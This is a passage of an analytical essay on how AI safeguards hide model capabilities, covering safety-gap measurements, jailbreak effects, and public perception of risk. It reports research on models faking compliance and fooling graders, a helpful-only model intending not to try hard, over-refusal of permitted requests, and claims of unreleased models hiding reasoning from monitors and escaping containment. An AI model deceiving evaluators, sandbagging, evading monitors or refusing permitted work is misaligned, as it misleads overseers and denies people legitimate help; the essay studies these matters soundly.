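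Safeguards probably hide only modest help from a beginner who wants to do physical work. Hong and colleagues found no clear gain even with the classifiers off, though they tested older models. Models help much more with written and computer-based work, but the novices in Zhang's study seem to have got that help from models that still had safeguards. Neither study supports the idea that the refusals of 2025 were the only thing preventing an ordinary user from making a weapon.

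Refusals probably deprive trained people of more help than they do novices. The Mythos 5 testers got the most from the model when they already knew enough to question it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this, but they could check it on only one task, and nearly all their participants were beginners. If the pattern holds, scientists lose the most, though very few of them want to hurt anyone. Anthropic's planned access scheme would restore some of the lost help to vetted biologists.

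The attackers who could gain the most may not need to get past a refusal. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biology capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It doesn't believe such states are currently prioritizing this.

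## Experiments that measure the gap between refusing and being able

Only Anthropic could compare the helpful-only Mythos 5 with the public product in a single trial, because nobody else has both versions. But outside researchers can download an open-weight model, test it, remove its refusals and test it again. They still have to work out whether the resulting answers are the best the model can give, and several experiments suggest that they often aren't.

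### Accuracy multiplied by compliance

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, ran this comparison on five sizes each of Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, actionable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in that capability between the released model and the same model without its refusals.

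The team multiplied two easier measurements as a substitute for the ideal test, in which they would have asked realistic dangerous questions and checked the answers against an expert's. As far as they know, no such test exists, and publishing one could itself be dangerous.

One measurement is accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. In case a model does refuse, the researchers ignore what it writes and count the most probable of the four options as its answer. The other measurement is compliance, the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers, as judged by another language model. The biology set contains 283 such requests.

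Llama-3.1-405B, the largest model, had an accuracy of 0.85 on biology and a compliance rate of 0.03, so its score, the product of the two, was about 0.03. Without refusals, accuracy stayed at 0.85 but compliance rose to 0.80, which raised the score to 0.68. The gap of 0.65 comes entirely from the change in compliance.

The table gives the same calculation for each size of Llama, using the rounded figures that Dombrowski and colleagues published and one of their two methods of removing refusals.

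| Llama-3 model | Accuracy, as released | Compliance, as released | Compliance, refusals removed | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.65 |

The gap widens overall as models grow, as the researchers conclude, but it dips at 70 billion parameters because the released 70B model already answered 18% of the dangerous requests, so its refusals hid less. With the other method of removing refusals, the gap fell from 0.73 at 8 billion parameters to 0.66 at 70 billion, and the team couldn't apply that method to the largest model. The score without refusals is a steadier measure, since it rose with each increase in model size tested under both methods.

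The Qwen models show even more clearly that the gap depends on both how often a model refuses and what it can do once its refusals are removed. The 1.5B model complied with 75% of dangerous biology requests as released, so removing its refusals changed little, and its gap was 0.03. The 72B model complied with only 21%, and its gap was 0.60. More than half of that increase came from the larger model refusing more often, and the rest from what it could do without refusals. With the same removal method, the smallest Qwen model complied less often afterwards than before, so its gap was negative.

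The released versions of Llama 1B and 405B scored 0.01 and 0.03, so testing only those versions would have shown almost no difference between the two models. Without refusals, they scored 0.33 and 0.68.

### How far to trust the scores

Multiplying the two measurements assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on harmless exam questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the score is too high if the model is less accurate on the dangerous ones. The measure also gives credit for guessing. A model that picked answers at random and never refused would score 0.25, and the 1B model's 0.33 is only 0.08 higher.

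Other problems could make the scores too low. The team's shorter account, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), warns that the datasets are deliberately small and may not fully reveal what a model can do. One of the two removal methods also made models worse at answering harmless trivia questions. The 8B Llama's score for answer quality fell from 0.93 to 0.70, while the 405B model's fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test barely changed, so a researcher who relied on that test alone would have missed the drop in answer quality.

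Both model families date from 2024, and their safeguards consisted mainly of refusal training. The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 results are newer evidence that safeguards can hide a large ability, though that case involves classifiers and a closed model. By contrast, a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, helped with exploit development and offensive cyber operations without resistance in a joint test by AISI and CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 is the strongest open-weight model they had tested on such tasks, but its cyber safety gap is probably close to zero because the released version refuses so little. A larger or newer model has a larger gap only if its developer has trained it to refuse.

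### What a jailbreak does to the answer

People who can't alter a model have to use a jailbreak, which can also make its answers worse. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this damage. Judging the quality of weapon instructions takes an expert, so the team used questions with known answers, including school maths, competition maths and multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. They made models refuse these questions, got past the refusals with eight jailbreaks, and compared the answers with those of the original, unrestricted models.

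The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ original accuracy

Only questions that the jailbroken model answers count towards its accuracy, so that the tax doesn't confuse failed jailbreaks with poor answers. Llama-3.1-70B normally got 93.9% of the school maths problems right. The most damaging jailbreak had a tax of 91% on that model, reducing its accuracy to about 8%. The highest tax in the study was 92%.

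Some jailbreaks barely reduced the quality of the models' answers, so the models still had the ability and the other jailbreaks had failed to bring it out. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how good the answers were. Larger models didn't lose less quality than smaller ones, and harder problems didn't consistently lead to larger losses.

Making a model refuse maths is artificial, so the team also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku with Anthropic's own refusal training. They rewrote maths problems to be about topics such as bombs and drug trafficking, which led Claude to refuse most of them. To check that the odd wording wasn't making the problems harder, they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions. Some jailbreaks got Claude to answer over 99% of the harmful-sounding problems, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. This result is probably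 a better guide to commercial models than the 92%, although it comes from one fairly old model.

A user without an answer key may not notice the loss in accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, a jailbroken model worked through a problem about smugglers' pay in detail but made a mistake partway and answered 7 kilograms instead of 20. Jailbreaks could also make models less capable in tests of safeguards. When AISI's jailbreak couldn't reliably get Fable 5 to complete a long attack, for example, the jailbreak itself may have made the model worse at the task.

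### Answers that are wrong on purpose

A model can also give a bad answer deliberately. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) studies models that answer harmful requests with responses that look dangerous but are subtly wrong or otherwise useless. In one such response, the open-weight model QwQ-32B explained how to make two chemicals that don't exist.

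To find out how often models prefer pretending to comply over refusing, the team gave more than 80 models a set of clearly harmful requests and told them they could refuse, comply, or pretend to comply while giving a flawed answer. The instructions included an example of each option and balanced arguments for all three. Each model reasoned about the choice, stated it and then wrote its response, which let the researchers distinguish a deliberately poor answer from an incompetent one.

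The results varied widely, even between models from the same company. GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never faked an answer. Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 faked answers more readily than Grok 3, and in Google's Gemini family, faking was more common in newer and larger models. Qwen3-32B faked 19.4% of its answers when it reasoned at length first and 5.1% when it didn't. But across four sizes of Qwen3, the averages were 5.5% and 3.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

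Panfilov and colleagues looked for a cause of the faking but didn't find one. Faking correlated only weakly with general capability (0.21, not statistically significant), and comparing different stages of training showed no clear effect. On nine models, the faking rate was also unrelated to how often the model lied in a separate test of honesty under pressure.

These rates come from a test that offered faking as an option, so a user who just sends a harmful request would probably see faking less often. Models also seem to fake compliance without being offered the option. The paper cites studies in which OpenAI and Anthropic found that models appeared to comply with a jailbreak but gave a safe answer, which caused errors in the automated grading.

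### Eight graders and a lie detector

Researchers usually have a language model judge whether a jailbreak has worked, to avoid reading thousands of harmful answers themselves. Panfilov and colleagues tested eight of these graders on answers that looked harmful but were safe and deliberately flawed. They told models to write these answers and discarded any refusals.

The fakes fooled all eight graders. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most harmful, fakes by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus averaged 0.93 across the graders, and those by Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.91. Fakes by GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were exceptions, scoring less than 0.2. More capable models generally wrote more convincing fakes. The two graders that consider an answer's quality as well as whether the model complied did no better.

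One of those two was a version of StrongREJECT, which Dombrowski and colleagues used to measure compliance. Some of the compliance they measured could therefore be fake, and the true gap could be smaller than reported. Nobody knows whether their modified Llama and Qwen models gave fake answers, so the problem may not have affected their results.

The researchers had more success examining the models' internal states. They trained a probe on pairs of statements about the same fact, one honest and one dishonest, and then applied it as a model wrote an answer. In three open models of 32 billion parameters, the probe flagged at least 99.6% of the faked answers to harmful requests and between 0.5% and 4.8% of ordinary answers to harmless requests.

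That alone doesn't prove much, because the probe might have been reacting to harmful subjects rather than to dishonesty. To check, the team used the maths problems from *The Jailbreak Tax*. They found problems that a model could solve in the harmless version, then told it to give safe but deceptive answers to the harmful-sounding version. A wrong answer was then almost certainly deliberate, while a correct one showed that the model had ignored the instruction.

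The probe separated deliberate errors from correct answers with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 96% in QwQ-32B, 73% in Qwen3-32B and only 8% in the smallest Qwen3 model. The team also shifted QwQ-32B's internal state along the direction the probe had found. This lowered the rate of wrong answers to 5% or raised it to 96%, depending on which way they shifted it, so the probe had found something that affects the model's behaviour.

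A simpler method worked about as well as the probe. GPT-5 could usually spot a fake answer if it also read the model's reasoning, because the model often wrote down its intention to deceive. Neither method is fully dependable. The probe failed on a model whose written reasoning didn't match what it was doing, and only the developer of a closed model can apply a probe to it.

### When a helpful-only model holds back

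Helpful-only models are supposed to avoid these problems. Anthropic checked whether its helpful-only version of Mythos 5 was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The biology and chemistry results depend partly on that version, so sandbagging would have led the company to underestimate the danger.

Anthropic sampled 2,440 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities. Of these, 1,700 came from automated biology tests of the helpful-only model, and the rest from tests of Mythos 5 on cyber tasks and AI research. Claude Mythos Preview graded each one for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort. A researcher then read the nine transcripts that scored above a low threshold.

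In six of the nine cases, the helpful-only model considered refusing but then decided to make a proper attempt. In two, its reasoning included an intention not to try too hard on the most sensitive part of a biosecurity task. The ninth was harmless because the model had only declined to game a benchmark. In some transcripts, the model also recognised that it was probably in a test and used that to justify helping.

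Anthropic found no case in which these doubts led the model to refuse or do materially worse work. It says the doubts add "some uncertainty" to its conclusions but probably had little effect. The model usually helped even while expressing concern, and it tended to point out weaknesses in its own answers. Several of the most important tests, such as the crop-disease exercise, were also harmless, so the model had no reason to withhold help.

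Eight doubtful transcripts out of 1,700 is a low rate, and Anthropic's conclusion seems reasonable. But the check would work best on a model that writes down its hesitation. If a model gave a weaker answer without saying so, the grader would have to detect this from the answer alone, and Panfilov's results suggest that graders are bad at that.

### What an unguarded answer says about ability

If an answer gets past the safeguards but is wrong, and the grader doesn't notice, the experiment overstates what the model can do. The wrong answer may be a deliberate fake or an ordinary mistake. Graders are most likely to miss these errors in biology and chemistry, where answers are hard to check.

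The answer understates the model's ability if the jailbreak or the removal of refusals has damaged the model, or if the model is holding back. An expert who spots the mistakes in a fake recipe might also underestimate the model by concluding that it lacks the knowledge, when it may have been able to give a correct one and avoided doing so. In the maths tests, the models could solve the problems that they deliberately got wrong.

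A model's answer reflects its underlying ability well when the tester can verify the answer and has reason to think the model was unimpaired and trying. To check the second condition, the tester can give the model harmless tasks of similar difficulty before and after removing its refusals, and see whether the scores change. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to unrestricted versions of their models, which would provide the same kind of baseline for harmful tasks.

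Cyber tests are easier to interpret because a fake exploit fails the automatic check, so success is strong evidence of ability. A failure is still ambiguous, since the model might lack the skill, the jailbreak might have impaired its performance, or the model might not be trying.

### Open-weight models without refusals

These experiments matter more because researchers are not the only people who have models without refusals. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that by May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 open-weight models whose refusals had been removed by one particular method, up from about 600 in 2024. Models altered by other methods would add to the total.

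The count doesn't show how many people use these models or how capable the models are. Many of the 6,000 are presumably variants of the same few originals. The developers can't tell how many people use them either, because the models run on users' own computers without an internet connection.

Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told WXXI News that removing a model's refusals used to take a senior data scientist, but that new tools let anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 do it. A laptop at that price can only run a small model, though, and in the Llama tests the smallest models showed the least knowledge of dangerous biology.

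Security researchers use these models to study attacks, and police forces may use them to simulate terrorist plots. People also use them for harm, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. For example, someone in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at a research centre in Nebraska, worries less about the information than about how enthusiastically some altered models encourage violent plans. None of the scores above measures this encouragement, which is a matter of behaviour rather than ability.

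The strongest open-weight models trail closed models by much less than laptop models do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. The estimate comes from specific cyber tasks and simulated networks, so it doesn't show how far these models trail in biology. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the open-weight models are much cheaper to run than the closed ones, and that AISI expects defenders to have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

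A lag of a few months can mean a big difference in ability when models are improving quickly. Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2 in the joint test by AISI and CAISI, was still far behind the leading US models. But the public versions of those US models block much of this work. An ordinary user who asks for an exploit may therefore get more from K3 than from GPT-6 Astra with its default safeguards, even though Astra is probably much better at writing exploits.

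## What users and the public conclude from what they see

A user who gets an exploit from Kimi K3 and a refusal from GPT-6 Astra could easily conclude that K3 is better at hacking. Some people worry that if safeguards hide what the strongest models can do, the public may make a similar mistake and think AI is less dangerous than it is.

### The masking argument

In its simplest form, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

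1. People judge how dangerous AI is by what assistants do for them.
2. Safeguards remove dangerous outputs from what people see.
3. Nothing else corrects the impression this leaves.
4. Therefore, the public underestimates the danger.

The claim that safeguards remove dangerous outputs has the best support, at least for hacking. With its default safeguards, Astra completed hardly any of the exploit tasks it could do for vetted defenders. The evidence is weaker in biology, where novices got a good deal of help from models that still had safeguards.

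The argument also has an unstated assumption that people treat the answers they get as a fair sample of what the model can do. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that an assistant could write a working exploit, asks for one and gets a refusal. If a capable model and an incapable one would both refuse 95% of the time, the refusal is no evidence either way, so the estimate should stay at 20%. Without safeguards, a capable model would probably have written the exploit, and a user who could check that it worked would have raised the estimate to nearly 100%.

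In this example, the safeguards keep the user from correcting their estimate but don't introduce a new error. The user ends up underestimating the danger only if 20% was too low to begin with, or if they mistake the refusal for a lack of ability. The masking argument is therefore more plausible when models are improving quickly, because an estimate that was reasonable a year ago may now be far too low.

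### What people notice about AI

Survey evidence gives some support to the idea that people judge AI by what they see it do. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States about a fictional chatbot. Its 24 scenarios drew on publicly reported incidents and illustrated 12 ways AI systems fail. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in the output, such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but often unaware of failures that begin earlier, such as in how a developer collects data.

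Users may well overlook a capability that safeguards hide, since it doesn't show up in the output either. But the survey didn't test this. One of its scenarios about failed safety guardrails actually describes an over-refusal, in which Waso declines an author's request for a story with child characters.

Li and colleagues also review earlier research on how use relates to perceived risk. In one study, people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. In another, people thought most chatbot risks were unlikely, except for unhelpful answers and misinformation. Both results fit the masking argument, since users often see mistakes but never see an attack. They also have simpler explanations. People who expect benefits from AI are more likely to use it, and unhelpful answers are far more common than attacks.

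The same review counts against the masking argument in one respect, because it mentions widespread public concern about dangers nobody has yet observed, such as rogue AI. Some of people's fears evidently come from sources other than their own chats.

Researchers rarely ask users about the dangers that safeguards hide. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of ways to make chatbot users more aware of risks, includes a question on how much six risks concern them: incorrect information, harmful advice, manipulation, bias, loss of privacy and overreliance. Hacking and weapons aren't on the list, though a participant might think of them under harmful advice.

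We found no study that isolates the effect of refusals on how dangerous people think AI is. An experiment to measure this would need to randomly assign people to at least three groups. One group would ask an assistant for something that seems hazardous and get a refusal. Another would make the same request and get a competent answer, with a harmless task standing in for the hazardous one. A third would use the assistant only for ordinary work. If the people who got answers became more worried than the other two groups, safeguards would be hiding information that changes opinions. Refusals would be misleading people if those who received them became less worried than those who did ordinary work.

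### How people react to a refusal

Existing experiments mostly measure whether people like refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 exchanges with an AI system that refused never, occasionally or often. Participants liked correct answers best, then false ones, and refusals least, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Adding an explanation made occasional refusals more acceptable but didn't help when refusals were frequent.

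Participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues rated answers from the systems that sometimes refused as no more accurate than answers from the one that never did. The researchers had thought an occasional refusal might make a system seem careful, so that people would trust its other answers more. When a system refused, participants read only that it was unable to answer, sometimes because it lacked information or had found conflicting information, so people might react differently to a refusal on safety grounds. Still, the result gives little reason to expect users to work out what lies behind a refusal.

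In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues studied how people react to safety refusals. They gave 480 people queries that could be innocent or harmful, told them which motive to imagine, and showed them one of five kinds of response, ranging from a flat refusal to a full answer. Participants rated the response on measures such as helpfulness, frustration and whether it was ethically appropriate, but they did not rate how capable or dangerous the model seemed.

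Among responses that withheld information, people preferred partial compliance, which gives general information without usable detail and doesn't mention refusing. It cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. OpenAI's safe completions work in a similar way. Zheng and colleagues say partial compliance creates an illusion of compliance, so the way of withholding information that annoys people least also gives them the least reason to suspect that the model could have said more. A developer that follows its users' preferences may therefore hide more of what its model can do.

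Participants also preferred full answers when they imagined a malicious motive. The experiment is a poor test of how much it alarms people to watch a model help a wrongdoer, because the participants were playing a role and the queries were mild. In one example, the user asks for classic jokes, and the malicious motive is to turn them into something offensive.

A refusal could also make AI seem more dangerous. A company has little reason to block something its model can't do, so a user might take a block as a sign that the model can do it. This reasoning is sound up to a point, but it is less reliable for a product with a safety margin as wide as Fable 5's.

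Some users see a refusal as a judgement about themselves. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports interviews with people who had used language models for mental health support. Many thought the model had wrongly classified them as a risk, and they felt frustrated, insulted or watched. One had been talking about how alcohol affects people as they age, and the model treated this as a request for medical advice. Another would have preferred the model to ask what they meant before refusing. Their conclusions were about how the model had treated them and had little to do with whether it could help someone build a weapon.

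### People who never ask

Most users may see little danger simply because they use assistants for emails, homework and programming, and never ask for anything hazardous. If so, they would see much the same thing with every safeguard switched off.

Anthropic's figures for Fable 5 fit this explanation, since the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and many of those sessions were probably harmless. The 5% figure doesn't show what share of users have seen a safeguard trigger. If every session had an independent 5% chance of triggering one, someone with 20 sessions would have a 64% chance of seeing it happen at least once. More likely, the triggers are concentrated among a minority of users.

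Even a user who sees a fallback may not have asked for anything that would have changed their mind about how dangerous AI is. A student whose question about cell biology goes to Opus 4.8 misses a better answer, but that answer wouldn't have shown them anything dangerous. Masking affects users directly only when they ask for something dangerous that the model could do and that they would recognise as dangerous if they saw it. Ordinary users probably do this very rarely.

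The masking argument can survive this objection if it relies on secondhand reports instead of direct experience. Without safeguards, even if only one user in a thousand asked for an exploit, some of them would post the results, and journalists would write about them. Safeguards prevent everyone else from learning about the capability this way. On this version of the argument, masking mainly affects the people others rely on for information, such as security researchers, reporters and enthusiasts who try every new model on release day.

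This version seems easier to defend, but most readers can't tell a working exploit from a convincing fake, and the jailbreak experiments showed that even automated graders often can't recognise a useless answer to a harmful request. If the public could see every dangerous-looking output, people might become more worried without becoming better informed.

### When refusals look like censorship or incompetence

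People can draw other conclusions from over-refusal. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested how language models respond to requests for help getting round rules that don't deserve obedience, such as rules that are unjust, absurd or imposed by an authority with no right to do so. They generated 1,290 requests, including a control group about fair rules, and sent them to 18 model configurations from seven families. The models refused 75.4% of the requests about bad rules.

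The models often discussed what was wrong with the rule but still declined to help. They also refused when helping would have required no dangerous knowledge. The researchers chose cases where almost anyone would agree that the rule was bad. However, they tested the models without the instructions that a company would normally add, and they used another language model to classify the answers, so the refusal rate in a consumer app could be different.

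In one case, a journalist working under an authoritarian government asked for help evading censorship. One model gave useful advice and another refused. A person who got the refusal could reasonably call it censorship, and nothing in the refusal would suggest that AI is powerful.

Pattison and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of 32 models, in which the correlation between a model's safety score and its rate of over-refusal was 0.89. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too. If developers can't break that link, stronger safeguards will also produce more refusals that users find silly, and each refusal will be weaker evidence that it is hiding something dangerous.

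Before today's assistants existed, critics made a related complaint about early text and image generators, calling their content filters "safety theater". They argued that companies were blocking rude or embarrassing outputs to protect themselves from liability and calling this safety. People who ran into the filters would then dismiss all talk of AI safety, including warnings about catastrophic risks. The evidence was mostly complaints on social media, so it is hard to know how many people reacted this way.

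One reply to the critics, which also applies to the masking argument, is that people who enjoyed image generators already knew the software could produce violent or offensive pictures. Seeing one wouldn't have changed their minds, because they thought the benefits were worth it or that someone would fix the problems. Similarly, some people who seem relaxed about AI today may know that it can help with attacks but give this less weight, in which case removing the refusals wouldn't persuade them.

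Fable 5 revived the complaint in June 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* reports that the model's blunt safety barriers angered some developers and users and added to a debate over who should control dangerous AI capabilities. This complaint is partly about power, but users who object that a company keeps the best version for itself and its chosen partners must also believe that version is worth having.

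Security professionals object, more practically, that safeguards slow them down whenever a model refuses to analyse malware or explain an exploit. Bianco (2026) argues this in *The safety penalty*, on the blog of Cisco's security research group, and his main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so staff had to switch to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and the switch delayed their response. Bianco recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse and have another model ready.

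Bianco argues that defenders increasingly accept these restrictions without getting a more capable model in return, because open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. This is doubtful as a general claim about hacking, since Kimi K3 was far behind the leading US models in the joint government test, but it may be true of the capabilities a defender can actually use. Bianco does recognise that the newest frontier models have stronger cyber capabilities as well as tighter guardrails. Experts can tell that a model is both powerful and unhelpful, so the safeguards may mislead them less than they mislead people who know the model only from the app.

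### What else people hear

Some public information does correct the impressions people get from using AI products. Developers publish system cards with scores for dangerous capabilities. The US government's order to restrict Fable 5 and the Hugging Face break-in were both international news. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a "marked rise" in AI-aided cyberattacks since September, according to Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models* (2026). The Centre attributed some of the attackers' new speed and persistence to cheap open models.

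People who never see a dangerous output can therefore still read about one, but they have to trust whoever describes it, often the company selling the model. Two disputes from 2026 show how badly this can work.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous for public release. The company claimed the model was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Financial Express' *Claude Mythos overhyped?*, Anthropic reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tools had missed in five million tests.

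Without access to the model, members of the public could only decide whom to believe.

Some of the people who took the claims seriously had access to the model. NewsX's *'Mythos Drama'* reports that officials at Cisco and the security company CrowdStrike called such tools a turning point and said work that once took months now took minutes. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, warned that open-weight models could match these abilities within months and allow widespread ransomware. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy said systems like this could create "weapons we can't even envision".

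Two days after the announcement, the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the affair as "BS from self-delusion" and argued that smaller, cheaper models could probably get similar results. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had given no independent comparisons, that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model, and that it was unclear how much people had helped produce the results.

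Planet Earth and Beyond's *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is* presents a strong form of the marketing theory. It calls the timing suspicious because Anthropic had just faced complaints about its programming assistant and a leak of the assistant's source code, and was planning to sell shares to the public. It argues that an AI too dangerous for people "to even try, let alone verify" would be a perfect way to bury the bad news. The author admits that none of this proves the model was a fraud.

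Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, takes a more moderate view in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He writes that the tests were easier than real attacks because sandboxing was off, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified set-up, and that the model was only an incremental improvement. He feels that the public was played "to a certain degree", but he also thinks the demonstration proved the need for better regulation. Financial Express reports that he praised Anthropic for holding the model back.

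Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher known for helping to stop the WannaCry ransomware attack in 2017, questioned the economics of finding a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic had spent nearly $20,000 to find it, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Anthropic* (2026). Hutchins said the company itself admitted that attackers couldn't exploit the flaw. He noted that OpenBSD has about 0.1% of the market and pays no bounties, so few people had a reason to look for flaws in it. If so, the flaw's age is better evidence of a lack of interest than of how hard it was to find.

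The objection about cost is weaker than the one about lack of interest. $20,000 is a lot for a hobbyist, but not for a government or a successful ransomware gang. The flaw could let a remote attacker crash a machine, so Hutchins presumably meant that nobody could use it to take control of the machine.

### Which claims outsiders checked

Outsiders eventually checked some of these claims. The security company AISLE tried to reproduce one of Anthropic's finds, a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, with eight open-weight models. All eight succeeded, including one with only 3.6 billion parameters. Some critics thought this result settled the dispute over Anthropic's claims.

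AISLE's result is less conclusive than it seems because, as Marcus notes, the open-weight models worked on a simplified version of the problem. Anthropic's retests of the Amazon report raised the same issue, though there the company was on the other side of the argument. AISLE's result shows that small models can do part of the work, but the search may be the part that takes the most resources.

Other criticisms came from close readings of Anthropic's own documents. The security blog Flying Penguin pointed out that Mythos Preview's success rate on the Firefox engine fell from 72.4% to about 4% without two particular flaws, as Anthropic's system card acknowledged. The model could exploit those two flaws very reliably, but the headline figure makes its skill look much broader than it was. Mythos 5's score on the Firefox test may be misleading in the same way.

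Ta Nea also reports that Tom's Hardware revised its coverage to explain that humans had reviewed only about 198 of the "thousands" of previously unknown flaws. The rest were unconfirmed, though not necessarily false. Anthropic promised a public report on the findings and fixes by 6 July, so readers in April had to wait three months for it or trust the company's claims.

| Claim in April 2026 | What the evidence shows |
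|---|---|
| Small, cheap models could do the same (LeCun) | Partly true: eight open-weight models reproduced one flaw in a simplified set-up |
| Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws (Anthropic) | Humans had reviewed about 198 at the time |
| Open-weight models could catch up within months (Stamos) | Two models later trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, but Kimi K3 was far behind the leading US models |
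| Outsiders can't evaluate the model (Khlaaf) | True for the public, but AISI later tested it |
| The announcement was marketing (several critics) | Testing the model can't settle this |

AISI's test is the best independent evidence about the model itself. The model could link many steps into a full attack, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's dismissal. However, it succeeded against a simulated network with no active defenders, which doesn't support Yampolskiy's talk of unimaginable weapons. The sceptics were right that Anthropic's presentation made some results look stronger than they were, but the evidence since April suggests the underlying ability was real.

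The announcement could be true even if it was also marketing. Fortune notes that Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after it filed confidentially for a share offering. A sceptic could say that Anthropic dropped its claim of danger once it stood to make money. Anthropic says it had built adequate safeguards in the meantime, but an ordinary user can't check this without trying to break them.

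If people hear warnings about dangerous capabilities but dismiss them as marketing, they can become as complacent as they would if masking hid those capabilities from them. Outside testing could help, but letting people see more dangerous outputs might not, because a demonstration controlled by the developer could also look like marketing.

### The Axios report on unreleased models

In November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cites more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some said the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. The debates covered whether to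 keep future models inside the companies, and even whether to train new ones.

The sources disagreed about how bad the problem was. Some thought researchers could fix it, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. They gave two main reasons for concern. Models that learn by trial and reward get better at cheating to earn the reward, including by bypassing safety measures. The most advanced models had also shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving monitors a cover story.

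The claims are hard to check because the sources are anonymous and the models are private. But in the replies Mills quotes, the companies don't deny that stronger models exist. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed a recent model's training to allow for more security.

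Some evidence of the models' power was also already public. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, so mathematics is an unusually good way to show outsiders that a hidden model is strong. But a correct proof doesn't show that the model is dangerous or hard to control. As evidence of that, Mills cites the Hugging Face break-in, which shows that models have escaped control before but not that the newest ones can't be contained.

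The marketing theory fits this report less well than it fits the Mythos announcement. Several sources accused executives of losing touch with the risks, and investors would presumably worry about products that can never go on sale. Still, employees may own shares and benefit if investors think their company has extraordinary technology. People who worry about safety may also be more willing to talk to a reporter, so two dozen sources can't show how common the fear is among thousands of employees.

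The claims in the Axios article became stronger as others repeated them. The article cites "sources familiar with the internal debates" and says some of the people it spoke to worked outside the companies, but its headline attributes the alarm to employees. Two days later, Novara Media opened its story by saying that more than two dozen OpenAI and Anthropic employees were developing models too powerful to release safely. Its headline said the latest models would soon be able to "trick us", but this was based on one researcher, who had said it would happen if companies kept making models smarter than people.

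A reader of the later version would be more alarmed than the original evidence justifies. Using ChatGPT or Claude wouldn't correct this impression, because the models in question aren't in those products. Hiding a capability can therefore lead the public to overestimate or underestimate it, depending on what people hear and whom they trust.

### An attempt to show people directly

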